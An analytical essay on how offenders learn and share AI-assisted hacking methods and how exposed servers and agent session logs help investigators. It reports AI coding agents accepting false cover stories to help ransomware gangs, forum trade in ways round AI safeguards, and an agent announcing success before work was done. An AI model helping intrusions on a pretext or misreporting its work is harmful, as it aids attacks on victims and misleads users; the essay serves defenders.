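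Hughes and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection about silence. When a criminal technique works, somebody usually starts selling tools or lessons based on it, and Hughes and colleagues found almost no such trade in AI for hacking until the end of 2025. But this argument is weaker for AI than for earlier tools, because a legitimate company already sells the main product. They noticed that when members asked for certain automated bots, others told them to use the ordinary AI services. By 2026 members were advertising and requesting packaged "skills" for AI tools, so such a trade may now be starting.

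The extortionist Anthropic described was at work in about July 2025. A year later, Hughes and colleagues still saw no sign on open forums that AI had transformed hacking. If ordinary forum users are following the most capable offenders, they are at least a year behind in this kind of work. A forecaster can use that as a rough minimum for the delay, but only for people who learn and talk on open forums. Neither forum study covers autumn 2026, and the NCSC dated its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, two months after the last thread in either study.

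## How know-how spreads through forums, markets and leaks

In hacking, ordinary forum users seem to be at least a year behind the most capable offenders. How fast they catch up depends on what they still have to learn. Anyone can quickly post a program or a list of instructions to thousands of strangers, but it takes much longer to teach someone to judge which victims will pay or which results are too good to be true.

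### What a manual leaves out

In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, the political scientist Michael Kenney uses two Greek words for this difference. Techne is technical knowledge that people can write down in explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. Métis is practical knowledge that people gain by doing a task, and it varies from place to place.

Kenney spent five months interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain. In one of his examples, the two men al-Qaeda first picked as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001 had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but struggled even to rent a flat in California. Their replacements had lived in Germany for years. Similarly, the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 knew the city, and several had useful contacts from drug trafficking. These are a few well-known cases, and the attackers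 differed in much more than practical experience.

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputed the common view that online manuals could replace training camps and experience. His argument is weaker for computer crime, because software works much the same everywhere and an AI agent can carry out a manual's steps itself. But a fraudster still needs local knowledge to sound like a Spanish bank or find somebody to collect the money.

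Kenney also noticed that practice is dangerous for militants because neighbours or police may see them. A hacker can practise unnoticed on a private computer, especially with an open-weight model, but nobody can practise recruiting a money mule or selling stolen data without dealing with strangers, any of whom might be a police officer. This is another reason to expect technical skills to spread faster than the skills needed to get paid.

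Social learning theory, which the criminologist Ronald Akers developed, helps explain why people look for teachers even when written instructions are freely available. *Cybercrime, Differential Association, and Self-Control* (2021) sets out its four parts: the company people keep, the attitudes they pick up about whether an act is acceptable, the rewards and punishments they expect, and the people they imitate. Among 1,109 Americans surveyed for that study, those who had learned from others, online or offline, were more likely to admit to computer offences. People who already want to offend may seek out such company, so this correlation doesn't show that the company caused the offending.

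Morris and Blackburn (2009), in *Cracking the Code*, found that associating with offenders mattered more, relative to people's own attitudes, for serious computer crimes such as making malicious software than for guessing passwords. This is consistent with harder offences requiring more help, but it could also mean that serious offenders know one another.

### Teaching on forums

The best description of forum teaching is in *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of an older fraud in which offenders pose as the person in a set of sexual images and charge for conversation or pictures. Forum members posted free tutorials, apparently to earn reputation points. They also sold e-books that promised more profitable methods, and offered private tuition. Some tutorials were plagiarised, and members accused others of teaching things they had never done. Beginners had trouble telling good tutorials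 from bad ones, because judging a tutorial requires some of the knowledge it is meant to teach.

Tutorials mainly teach techne. People are more likely to learn métis through private tuition or a long exchange of questions and answers. Beginners have access to people who could help them in this way. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026), which groups forum members by their interests, found novices and experts together in a community interested in exploit kits (packaged tools for breaking into computers). But over 80% of the communities on the three forums it covers had fewer than 100 members, so good advice may not spread widely.

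Forum members also learn what to expect from fraud. In *Affordances, dread, and online fraud*, Wang and Dickinson (2026) studied more than 11,000 posts from the fraud section of Dread. They found that members could learn from the rewards others reported, while the setting distanced offenders from the consequences. A beginner's confidence might therefore grow faster than their skill.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign, up to the end of 2025, that forum users had developed a shared craft of prompting AI for crime, although they had expected one like that of AI-image enthusiasts. Members swapped methods for getting around AI companies' safeguards, but from late 2024 these methods usually stopped working within a week or so. Prompts also went out of date as companies changed their models. Many newcomers wanted to belong to a hacker community as well as learn from it, and did not want AI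 to replace its members.

Users of criminal forums seem to have taught each other more about AI in 2026. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes new AI channels on these forums, where self-described experienced users shared prompt templates, workflows and lessons from their experiments. Sophos did not check whether the advice worked.

### Hiring someone who already knows

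Offenders can hire a specialist instead of learning to use AI themselves. Since 1 January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can apply AI for others. Several known recruiters who had previously looked for programmers and con artists advertised for prompt engineers, people skilled at instructing AI models. Such help was already on sale in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which summarises the forum study by Dupont and colleagues, mentions posts offering hourly help with setting up models and connecting them to existing tools.

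Hiring a specialist is quicker than learning the skill, but the buyer doesn't acquire the specialist's know-how and is stuck again when the specialist leaves. A specialist also has only so many hours, though turning the work into a product largely removes that limit. Advertisements for specialists show demand, but nobody outside the forums knows how many competent people replied.

Benoît Dupont suggested to Help Net Security that researchers track the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. This would be easy to measure every month, since sellers have no reason to hide the claim, but they may exaggerate it to attract buyers. Sophos found one seller advertising a Claude connection in an update to Cobalt Strike, an established security-testing tool that criminals also use. Sophos thought this sort of relabelling mostly added convenience, so a rising share could partly reflect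 fashion.

### The trade in AI access

Criminals also buy and steal access to ordinary AI services. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market in stolen accounts and in keys, the codes that let software use a company's AI service. At the cheap end, criminals often default to free tools and stolen access. Many of the more expensive "criminal AI" products disappear quickly.

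According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or use it to make the activity look like the owner's. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks while attacking other organisations.

Sellers also cheat their own customers. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on forums in 2026, many involving fake Claude access.

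Buyers learn nothing about crime from access alone, but they get a tool to practise with and answers to technical questions. The fraud also makes the evidence about skill harder to interpret, because some of the beginners who complained on forums that Claude was useless may not have been using Claude.

### Public agent frameworks

A public agent framework gives an attacker more help than access to a model does, because it contains its developers' know-how as working software. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies and the French-speaking hacktivist, both from Anthropic's cases, used free frameworks such as PentAGI. Neither had to invent the general design, though both added their own tools or workflows.

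Forums help people find such software. In April 2026, Sophos saw a forum member recommend a free AI assistant for security testing and encourage others to explore its criminal uses. The member only had to name the program and describe what it did, because its developers had published the rest. The assistant runs entirely on the user's computer, so AI companies can't control how it is used.

### How quickly offenders reuse leaks

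Leaked criminal tools are easier to trace than advice, because copies often share recognisable code. The best-documented case is Mirai, malware that took over cameras, routers and other connected devices that still had default passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. It appeared in August 2016, and its source code was on a hacking forum by 30 September.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues report in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that a variant with a new way of attacking routers caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom on 26 November, 57 days after the release. By the end of February 2017, the researchers had collected 1,028 samples containing 48 different password lists, and had identified 33 separate clusters of control infrastructure.

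The release probably sped up copying, but eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* notes that several variants already existed before then. The number of infected devices fell from a peak of about 600,000 in late November to about 100,000 three months later, even though more people had the code. More operators did not increase the total because they were competing for the same vulnerable devices.

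Over a longer period, Mirai became a standard starting point. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) counted 13,281 pieces of malicious software for connected devices in 2016 (about 3% of them Mirai), 33,918 in 2017 (49%) and 80,853 in 2018 (31%). Although Mirai's share fell in 2018, the number of Mirai items rose from roughly 16,600 to 25,100.

Joven also lists earlier botnets whose source code leaked in 2008, 2012 and 2014, but Mirai was the first of its kind to become a high-profile threat. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) says that both Mirai's success and its code inspired others. Offenders may be less interested in a leaked tool that hasn't already worked for someone.

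In August 2021, an unhappy affiliate of the ransomware gang Conti posted the gang's training manuals on a criminal forum. Conti's internal chats were leaked in February 2022, and its source code in March. Abrams (2022) reports in *LockBit ransomware builder leaked online by “angry developer”* that a group called NB65 quickly used the code to attack organisations in Russia. Nobody can count the people who learned from the manuals, because reading one leaves no trace in the reader's software.

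The chats show that métis also spreads when experienced people change employers. *Money Over Morals* (2023) treats Conti as the successor to an earlier gang, Ryuk. Both relied on Trickbot, a criminal operation that supplied the initial infections. About 18% of known Trickbot aliases also appeared in Conti's chats, and the people using them did not need the leaked manuals.

The leak that Abrams reported on 21 September 2022 was easier to use. It was a builder for LockBit 3.0, a program that produces working ransomware once the user has edited a settings file. About a week later, a gang called Bl00Dy was using it (Paganini, 2022, *Bl00dy ransomware gang started using leaked LockBit 3.0 builder in attacks*). By August 2023, the security company Kaspersky had analysed 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 came from the leaked builder and at least 77 did not mention LockBit, according to TechRadar's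 *A whole new generation of LockBit ransomware could be here*.

| What became public | First clearly dated reuse | Evidence of wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code, 30 September 2016 | Within 57 days | 33 infrastructure clusters within 5 months |
| Conti source code, March 2022 | "Quickly", with no exact date | No count |
| LockBit 3.0 builder, about 21 September 2022 | About 1 week | 312 samples within 11 months |

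These measures of wide use are not equivalent, since one gang can produce many samples or run several clusters. Even so, reuse took weeks and wide use took months, whereas offenders needed three or four years for earlier technologies after the missing piece arrived. Leaked tools spread faster because offenders can skip most of the development work.

The builder may have spread faster than Mirai's code because it took less skill to use. Its users' experience probably helped too. Bl00Dy, for example, had already made ransomware from leaked Conti and Babuk tools, according to Security Affairs. After future leaks, the first copies are likely to come from experienced groups like Bl00Dy, with beginners following some time later.

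### Did offenders copy the AI attack method?

The fastest apparent spread of an AI method took about ten months. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group ran largely autonomous attacks. In September 2026, it reported that the same method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish that everyone copied the first group, though that wording could suggest it. Its investigators say the cases they describe were unconnected. Some operators built their own frameworks and others downloaded public ones. A person who downloads a framework is copying the security developers who wrote it, and those developers may never have heard of the state group.

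Independent discovery is also plausible because the idea is fairly obvious to anyone who uses coding agents. Legitimate programmers already run their agents in much the same way. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report was using Claude Code to break into networks three months before the November account appeared.

The spread may also have looked faster because Anthropic's investigators knew the pattern by November and could look for it. They chose their most notable cases to publish, so "every class" does not mean most offenders, or even most of those Anthropic caught.

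A shared general design cannot show whether a system was copied or developed independently. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a forecaster initially considers the two equally likely. If 95% of copied systems and 80% of independent ones would have this design, seeing it raises the probability of copying only from 50% to 54%. A strange shared detail would be much more informative. If it would appear in half of copied systems but only 1% of independent ones, finding it would raise the probability to about 98%.

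Researchers could recognize Mirai's scans because each message contained a number that matched the address it was sent to, which would happen by chance about once in four billion messages. To show that offenders copied an AI method, investigators would need a similarly distinctive detail, such as the same unusual wording or mistake in several groups' instruction files. Anthropic has not published a comparison of instruction files that looks for such details.

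The most likely explanation is a mixture, with public frameworks and ordinary coding tools as the main shared sources. If so, the next advance in agents could lead several criminal groups to similar methods at about the same time. A forecaster who expects the methods to pass from one group to another would then predict the spread too late.

### Can a saved file pass on skill?

Operators now save sets of instructions, which developers call "skills", that an AI agent can load when it needs to do a particular kind of task. If experienced offenders can put what they have learned into such files, their practical know-how, or métis, may become as easy to share as a leaked program.

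Criminals had ways of storing experience before AI. *From Pablo to Osama*, Kenney's comparison of Colombian drug smugglers and militant networks, describes how both learned from practice and stored the results in procedures. A person still had to carry out a written procedure and fill in what its author had forgotten, whereas an AI agent can do some of both.

In Anthropic's cases, the human operators in the Russian espionage group spent most of their time refining the skills that directed their AI agents. In some of the influence operations, which spread propaganda under false identities, the same doctrine files appeared almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people producing the material did not have to coordinate or even know about each other. One person was also building a course to teach the method.

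The judgement used in negotiation may be easier to write down than it seems. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses 51 leaked negotiations between the gang's affiliates and their victims, and finds that the affiliates followed a stable playbook. Much of their negotiating was routine enough that an AI could probably do it.

Still, nobody has shown that a beginner who buys one of these files can perform like its author. Demand for skills on forums is weak evidence that one can, since many members also wanted "dark AI" products that turned out to be of little use. The Russian group's constant revisions suggest that its files needed regular attention from someone who understood them. If a buyer can't revise a file, it becomes less effective as defences and models change.

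Researchers could test this in a closed practice environment. They would give one group of beginners a model alone, give another the model and an expert's file, and have the expert do the same tasks. The share of the expert's advantage that the file carries would be:

(success with the file − success without it) ÷ (expert's success − success without it)

Suppose beginners succeed 20% of the time without the file and 50% with it, while the expert succeeds 70% of the time. The file then gives beginners 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, of the expert's advantage. The researchers would next change the environment without updating the file. If the three rates became 20%, 25% and 60%, the share would drop to 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. That would mean beginners had gained the expert's past solutions from the file, but little of the expert's ability to find new ones.

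Until somebody runs such a test, it is reasonable to assume that saved files help other offenders do routine technical work but do little to teach them how to adapt it. The effect could still be large, because many victims have ordinary weaknesses that offenders can exploit without adapting anything.

### Whether to publish

Companies that catch offenders must decide how much to disclose. Anthropic says it publishes cases of serious misuse because it has a responsibility to do so, and because other AI developers, governments and the public need to recognise the same patterns. Offenders read these accounts too. Sophos found the administrator of one criminal forum posting about an attacker who had used Claude against Mexican government networks. The post set off a discussion in which members exchanged stolen Claude code.

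Older evidence suggests that criminals learn from defenders' reports. When early ransomware had flaws that let victims recover their files, the gangs usually fixed those flaws in the next version. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) takes this as a sign that the programmers read security reports. The fixes alone don't prove that, because the programmers could also have noticed that victims were recovering their files without paying.

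Media coverage may have given criminals the idea of using AI, but it also helped sell them bad products that were only relabelled chatbots. According to Rapid7, the original WormGPT closed in August 2023, but its name became so well known that unrelated sellers still use it for services that share none of its code.

Keeping a method private helps most when offenders would be slow to find it themselves. If several groups would discover it within four months anyway, secrecy delays offenders by at most four months, while defenders who haven't been told remain unprepared. The evidence that groups discover autonomous attacks independently therefore favours publishing at least the general method. It is a much weaker argument for releasing working instruction files, because the LockBit builder shows how quickly a finished tool can spread.

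Researchers at the security company Calif faced a similar choice over ransomware made with that builder. They had found a flaw that might let victims recover some files without paying. They published it after seeing that it no longer helped with newer versions, so the developer evidently already knew about it. They also wanted to report a second flaw that could permanently destroy data, because victims needed to know about it before deciding whether to pay.

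Leaks and detailed reports also help defenders, within limits. Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's released code to design their measurements. But Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, reports that existing decryption tools failed when the company tried them on files locked by ransomware from the leaked LockBit builder, because each independent gang kept its own keys.

A company can share the sensitive parts privately first and publish a less detailed account later. Anthropic already passes information to authorities and industry partners as well as issuing public reports. Private sharing helps the organisations included in it, but a small software firm or a local charity will probably hear about a new kind of attack only when someone publishes it. By then, offenders may have been using it for months.

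## What careless operators give away

Apart from what AI companies see in their own records, most detailed knowledge of how offenders use AI comes from offenders' mistakes. One ransomware operator left a server open to anyone who came across it. Another attacker signed up for a security company's free trial and installed its product on the computer they worked from. Investigators learned a lot from both, but each attacker already had many victims by then.

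| Mistake | What investigators get | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed server | Stolen data, target lists and tools | Warning victims, learning methods |
| Session logs left behind | Instructions, failures and the AI's reasoning | Learning methods |
| Reused identity | A link between a criminal alias and a personal account | Identifying the offender |
| Credentials written into code | A view of accounts or conversations the offender uses | Identifying the offender, following the money |
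| Offender infected or watched | Activity on the offender's own computer | Blocking attacks, finding more victims |

One slip often gives away several things. The young man who breached 14 companies left his session logs on someone else's server, and the logs contained his résumé.

### Open servers

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server that held more than 13,000 files. Its operator had scanned millions of internet addresses for React2Shell, the flaw that one of the Talos operators also exploited. The files confirm more than 900 break-ins. The operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code and find out why it missed targets.

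The files also show how the operator chose among victims. Scripts tested which stolen credentials were useful, and the operator took much more from organisations that looked valuable, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. Files taken from a tax advisory firm included clients' social security numbers and bank details.

A late warning helps some of these victims more than others. Between 10 and 21 April 2026, the operator archived more than 30,000 differently named files of a type that often contains passwords and access keys. A company that hears about the theft can cancel a key so that the thief's copy stops working, but the tax firm's clients can't cancel their social security numbers so easily. The DFIR Report notified the police and the major victims, and left the server's address out of its account.

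The ransomware operator belonged to Aur0ra, a gang that appeared in spring 2026. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, found the operator's working directory open to the internet, with results filed by victim. From April to July, the operator broke into more than twenty organisations in nine countries and gained extensive access to seventeen of them. The filing made it easier to work out whom to warn, and CloudSEK delayed publication until 27 August so that warnings could go out first.

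An open directory can also show what an attacker is still preparing. One that Rapid7 examined had separate folders for different ways of delivering malicious files, and others that seemed to be for testing how lures would look to a victim. Defenders who see such tests can look for the same methods in their own networks.

### What session logs add

Defenders could see attackers' mistakes before attackers used AI. Huntress' *Trial, Error, and Typos* points out that ordinary records from victims' computers often show attackers experimenting and reacting to failure, though published reports make attacks look smoothly planned. But these records seldom show what the attacker wanted, or why a failure led to a particular next step.

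Some older leaks, including Conti's internal chats and the negotiations in *Inside LockBit*, contain offenders' conversations, because gang members have colleagues and victims to talk to. Someone who works alone used to have much less reason to write anything down. With an AI agent, even a lone operator explains what they want in writing, and the log records each request alongside the commands that followed and their results.

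Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on 200 such logs from 19 March to 21 April 2026. They belonged to a Russian speaker who posed as an American patriot on Telegram to attract people to defraud. He also controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. The logs contain at least three facts that nobody could have learned from the clinic's machines.

- **Plans.** He discussed a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. He also asked how much he could make by pushing up the price of a cryptocurrency and then selling it, once his chatbot had 5,000 active users.
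- **Abandoned attempts.** He asked for a program that would spread itself across a network, and Gemini refused. When he couldn't get past a refusal, he moved on to something else. An attack that never happens leaves nothing on a victim's computer.
- **Reasons for failure.** Starting from a stolen collection of passwords, the AI found a possible way into a company's internal systems. The attempt failed because the session had grown so long that the model lost track of it.

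The last of these is especially useful to a forecaster. The company would have seen only that somebody tried to get in and stopped. The log shows that the attempt failed because the model handled long sessions poorly, so a newer model might have succeeded with the same operator and passwords.

The Aur0ra case also produced session logs. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered 28 chat sessions between the gang and Cursor, a coding agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, most of the agent's commands failed at first, but it revised them and some eventually worked. The logs include the model's reasoning as it accepted a false explanation of the hacking's purpose, so its developers could see where the safeguard failed.

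Outsiders can check this kind of evidence. Reuters read parts of the Aur0ra chats and identified six victims whom Gambit had not named, according to Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation. By contrast, when Anthropic described a state-sponsored group's largely autonomous attacks in November 2025, it published no technical traces that others could look for. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account and that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity.

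### Reading the logs with care

A session log accurately records what the operator and the AI wrote, but either may have written something false. Operators lie to the AI about their purpose, so a stated intention is more believable when it makes the operator look worse. A question about how much a fraud will earn is good evidence of a plan to defraud people, while a claim to be doing authorised testing is weak evidence either way.

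AI agents also announce successes too early. The title of Trend Micro's report refers to the Russian speaker's move to a new control server, which the AI completed in six minutes, between 12:42 and 12:48. The AI reported success, but when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, none of the infected computers had connected. They were not all back under his control until 15:22. The botnet took two hours and forty minutes to recover, partly because nobody had checked the AI's work.

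Figures for the AI's share of the work need the same caution. Trend Micro calculates that the operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI 89%. It also calculates that the AI wrote twelve times as many words as he did, though an 89-to-11 split is only about eight to one. Word counts are also a poor measure of who contributed what, because AI agents are wordy.

Logs may also cover only part of an operation. Gambit counted ten victims in Cursor-assisted work, while CloudSEK found more than twenty organisations in the operator's directory. If both companies were describing the same person, as seems likely, someone who read only the chats would have missed half the victims. Gambit found that the gang used the agent after it already had passwords or some other way in, so the chats are better evidence of what AI did inside a network than of how the gang got there. Reuters couldn't establish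 how much the agent had helped with the break-ins. Gambit's director of threat intelligence estimated that it probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster, but that is an informed guess.

### Names and keys

Servers and logs may reveal an operation in detail without identifying who ran it. *OPSEC Failures* (Cardiet, 2026) describes how the security company Flare identified people behind TeamPCP, a group the FBI holds responsible for tampering with two widely used software tools. Flare started with an alias that the group had used in its operations and that also appeared on a profile with a real name. Other public and leaked records connected that profile to more accounts.

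On 27 August 2026, Australian police charged two men over the attacks. No court has tested the charges. Flare published its account on the same day, so the timing doesn't show whether the police had followed the same trail.

A credential left in a program can also lead investigators to a person. The Bissa operator's scripts contained the access token of a Telegram bot that reported each new victim. Investigators used the token to find that the reports went to a private chat between the bot and one person, and they saw that person's username. A username isn't a legal name, but police can use it to start identifying the person.

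The Aur0ra operator's ransomware contained a key that let CloudSEK read a finished negotiation with a victim who had agreed to pay. CloudSEK then traced the money with TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. The wallet held 7 bitcoins, probably from several victims. They confirmed two ransom payments and found two more probable ones. All four passed through the same laundering network, but the gang and its affiliate split the money differently each time.

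The four traced payments are rare evidence of how offenders cash out. Most of the money passed through two collection points. If other affiliates also depend on these points, police or cryptocurrency exchanges might disrupt several offenders by acting there. Four payments are too few to show how common the arrangement is.

### Watching an attacker at work

In July 2025, an attacker researching another security product saw an advertisement for Huntress, started a trial and installed its monitoring software. The company's analysts recognised the computer from earlier incidents. They watched the attacker try to get into victims' accounts and removed their software after 84 minutes. Huntress first wrote that the attacker had probably noticed the software and removed it, then corrected this after checking with its analysts.

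Most of what Huntress learned came from the computer's browser history, which showed the attacker working almost every day from 29 May to 9 July. The attacker signed up for a workflow automation service in May and depended on it by the end of June. Huntress could see the visits to the service but few details of what the automated workflows did. A session log from an AI agent would probably have shown those details.

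This mistake helped protect people. Huntress found that the attacker's infrastructure had accessed 2,471 user accounts over two weeks, though its other detection methods had already caught many of these intrusions. Huntress then searched its records for the same traces and found 20 more compromised accounts. The attacker had got into many of those before Huntress began protecting them and was quietly keeping access. Huntress also built new detections for the attacker's infrastructure.

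Other offenders have exposed themselves to security companies in similar ways. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated an extortionist who was testing a tool to defeat the company's product on a machine with that product installed. The machine was connected to the victim's network, which gave the investigators a view of the extortionist's operation.

Some offenders' own computers get infected with malware. Cardiet describes a developer in North Korean cyber operations whose computer had an ordinary password-stealing program on it. The stolen data exposed the developer's tools and credentials, although Cardiet warns that the reports are second-hand. The makers of DanaBot, another piece of malware, accidentally infected their own machines.

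Defenders can't plan for accidents like these, but they can set up decoys. In another of Cardiet's cases, a group announced that it had breached a security company, but it had been collecting invented data from a decoy. Its repeated attempts to get in revealed technical details that helped the defenders track it. With a decoy, defenders can therefore detect an attacker who is still active, before any real customer loses anything.

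### How late the finds came

The value of discovering an operation depends on how long it had been running, how many people it had already harmed, and whether the discovery stopped it.

| Case | Ran before the find | Known harm by then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bissa scanner | About 7 months | More than 900 break-ins | Investigators warned victims; the bot was still active when they checked |
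| Telegram fraudster | 5 years, the last 8 months with AI | 29 website administrator accounts, 8 clinic computers, 1 emptied cryptocurrency wallet | Trend Micro published its findings |
| Huntress trial user | At least 6 weeks | 2,471 accounts accessed in 2 weeks | Huntress found 20 more accounts and built new detections |
| Aur0ra operator | About 3 months | More than 20 organisations | CloudSEK arranged warnings and traced payments |

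The durations are rough. The figure for Bissa comes from the dates of the operator's online storage accounts, which the operator may first have used for something else. For the Telegram fraudster, the table uses the discovery date of May 2026 given in Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* also says that subscribers first received the research in February, before the recovered logs begin.

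None of these companies reports an arrest or shows that its discovery ended the operation. Even removing the Aur0ra operator would not necessarily have stopped the gang. Vali Cyber reports that public trackers list 33 victims claimed by the whole gang, and only four of this operator's victims had appeared on the gang's leak site.

An operation can succeed even if it is later exposed, and the clearest example comes from Mexico. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes how one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against the agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that Gambit discovered the breach because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. By then the attacker had already taken citizens'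 records. Gambit withheld its full report until 10 April to give the victims time to respond.

Unit 42, which appears to treat this breach as part of a longer campaign, found that the attackers renewed their infrastructure in April and again in June. They had also left an interface to their AI models open to the internet. Being exposed had apparently neither stopped the attackers nor made them more careful. If a different group ran the later attacks, the case would be weaker evidence of persistence, but two groups would have made much the same mistake.

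The faster an offender moves from break-in to publication, the fewer victims a warning can still help. CloudSEK found that victims appeared on the leak site anywhere from barely two weeks to a couple of months after the Aur0ra operator's recorded access. Suppose an extortionist breaks into 10 companies a month for four months and publishes each one's data six weeks after getting in. If investigators find the server at the end of the fourth month and warn everyone that day, 15 of the 40 victims can still act before publication. If identifying and reaching them takes another month, only 5 can. Even fewer can prevent the theft, because the extortionist takes the data well before publishing it.

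Cardiet argues that mistakes like these help with attribution, prosecution and public reporting but not with detecting attacks, because researchers in her cases learned of them afterwards. She advises defenders to assume the attacker will make no mistakes. That is sensible for a company deciding what to monitor, since it can't count on someone finding the attacker's server by chance. Her conclusion fits the Mexican breach well but the Huntress case less well.

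It also applies less to mistakes an AI agent makes inside the victim's network. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes intrusions in which AI-assisted activity left behind descriptions of the attacker's reconnaissance and labels that could have exposed it. Claude uploaded a modified configuration to a firewall at an Australian energy utility, and the firewall then became unreachable. A victim could notice either sign during the attack, although the article doesn't report that anyone did.

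An exposed server can leave victims worse off, because other criminals look for such servers too. Zerofot, another operation in the same article, searched the internet for exposed files and directories and collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 hosts in about seven weeks. If a similar operation had found the Bissa server before the investigators did, it could have used the stolen keys against the same victims. Some of the Aur0ra chats were still online in July, about two months after the last of the recovered sessions.

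## Whether the advantage from careless operators lasts

Exposed servers and forgotten chat logs help investigators only as long as offenders keep leaving them behind, and there are good reasons to expect offenders to stop. Operators gain experience, and they can learn from published reports and arrests what others did wrong. They could also use AI agents to check their work for mistakes, much as the Russian espionage group used them to check its malicious software. Careless offenders are easier to catch, so those who remain should be more careful on average.

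Carelessness could just as plausibly continue. New offenders keep arriving, and Hughes and colleagues describe how beginners have long started with other people's tools, which they barely understand. Precautions take time and can drive away an offender's customers. An operator who uses AI to reach more victims also has more chances to slip. Suppose a beginner does 10 jobs, with a 1% chance of exposing themselves in each. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If they later cut the risk to 0.1% per job but do 500 jobs with AI's help, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

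AI agents are too new for much direct evidence on whether this advantage lasts. The best evidence comes from older criminal trades, where researchers saw what offenders did after police or security companies exposed them.

### Sellers who fled two closed markets

In July 2017, in Operation Bayonet, police closed AlphaBay and Hansa, two darknet markets where people traded drugs, stolen data and hacking tools under false names. The FBI took AlphaBay offline first, without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had been secretly running since June. When the Dutch police closed Hansa later in July, they announced that they had controlled it for 27 days. The operation gave sellers good reason to fear that the police knew who they were.

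Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied what the sellers did next. They used a search engine for darknet markets to look up the history of all 220 sellers who registered on a third market, Dream Market, in July and August. They traced 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Of these, 66% had kept both their username and the encryption key that customers could recognise them by. Another 20% had changed only the key, 8% only the username, and 6% both.

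The other 89 had no known past. Some were probably beginners, and others may have been experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. If all 89 were beginners, 34% of the sellers who had moved took a precaution that outsiders could see within two months of the most alarming police operation in these markets up to then. If all 89 were experienced, the figure is (45 + 89) ÷ 220, or 61%.

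Van Wegberg and Verburgh think the secret takeover of Hansa frightened sellers more than the disappearance of AlphaBay did. The timing supports this, because arrivals from Hansa levelled off after it closed while arrivals with no known past kept increasing. They also note that only 2% of the new vendors came from Hansa alone, against 50% from AlphaBay alone, but this is weaker evidence because Hansa was much smaller. Hansa had 1,733 vendors, according to server records analysed in *Risky Business?* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021), while the US attorney general put AlphaBay's total at more than 40,000. If those counts are comparable, identical reactions would have produced about 23 arrivals from AlphaBay for each one from Hansa, which is close to the actual ratio of about 25.

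Sellers of stolen data also seem to have kept to their habits. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that vendors' earlier moves between markets predicted their later ones both before and after a police operation.

### Whether experience makes people careful

Hansa's server is an unusually good source because it recorded every vendor, including those who had never made a mistake that outsiders noticed. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg used statistical software to sort the vendors into five types by experience, sales and activity on other markets, and compared the precautions each type took.

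| Vendor type | Vendors | Used an extra login check | Used a separate key on each market | No direct link to a mainstream Bitcoin service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 988 | 55% | 31% | 95% |
| Drug Dealers | 509 | 71% | 29% | 89% |
| Drug Lords | 110 | 82% | 26% | 79% |
| Digital Fraudsters | 103 | 44% | 25% | 80% |
| Cybercrime Elites | 23 | 57% | 29% | 52% |

The last two columns cover only vendors for whom van de Laarschot and van Wegberg had the relevant data.

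Drug sellers with more experience and sales were more likely to use the extra login check. They may have learned to be careful, or careful sellers may have lasted longer. The table compares different sellers at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them changed.

The use of separate keys hardly varied between the types, and the differences were not statistically significant. About 71% of the vendors known to be active elsewhere used the same key on more than one market, because it let customers recognize a trusted seller who had joined a new one.

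Successful sellers, however, were more likely than novices to cash out in a traceable way. Only 5% of novices had sent their earnings straight to a mainstream Bitcoin service, which police can order to identify its customers. Among the most successful sellers of digital goods, 11 of 23 had done so. Part of this difference is probably because sellers who receive more payments have more of them to trace, but success still did not make these sellers harder to follow.

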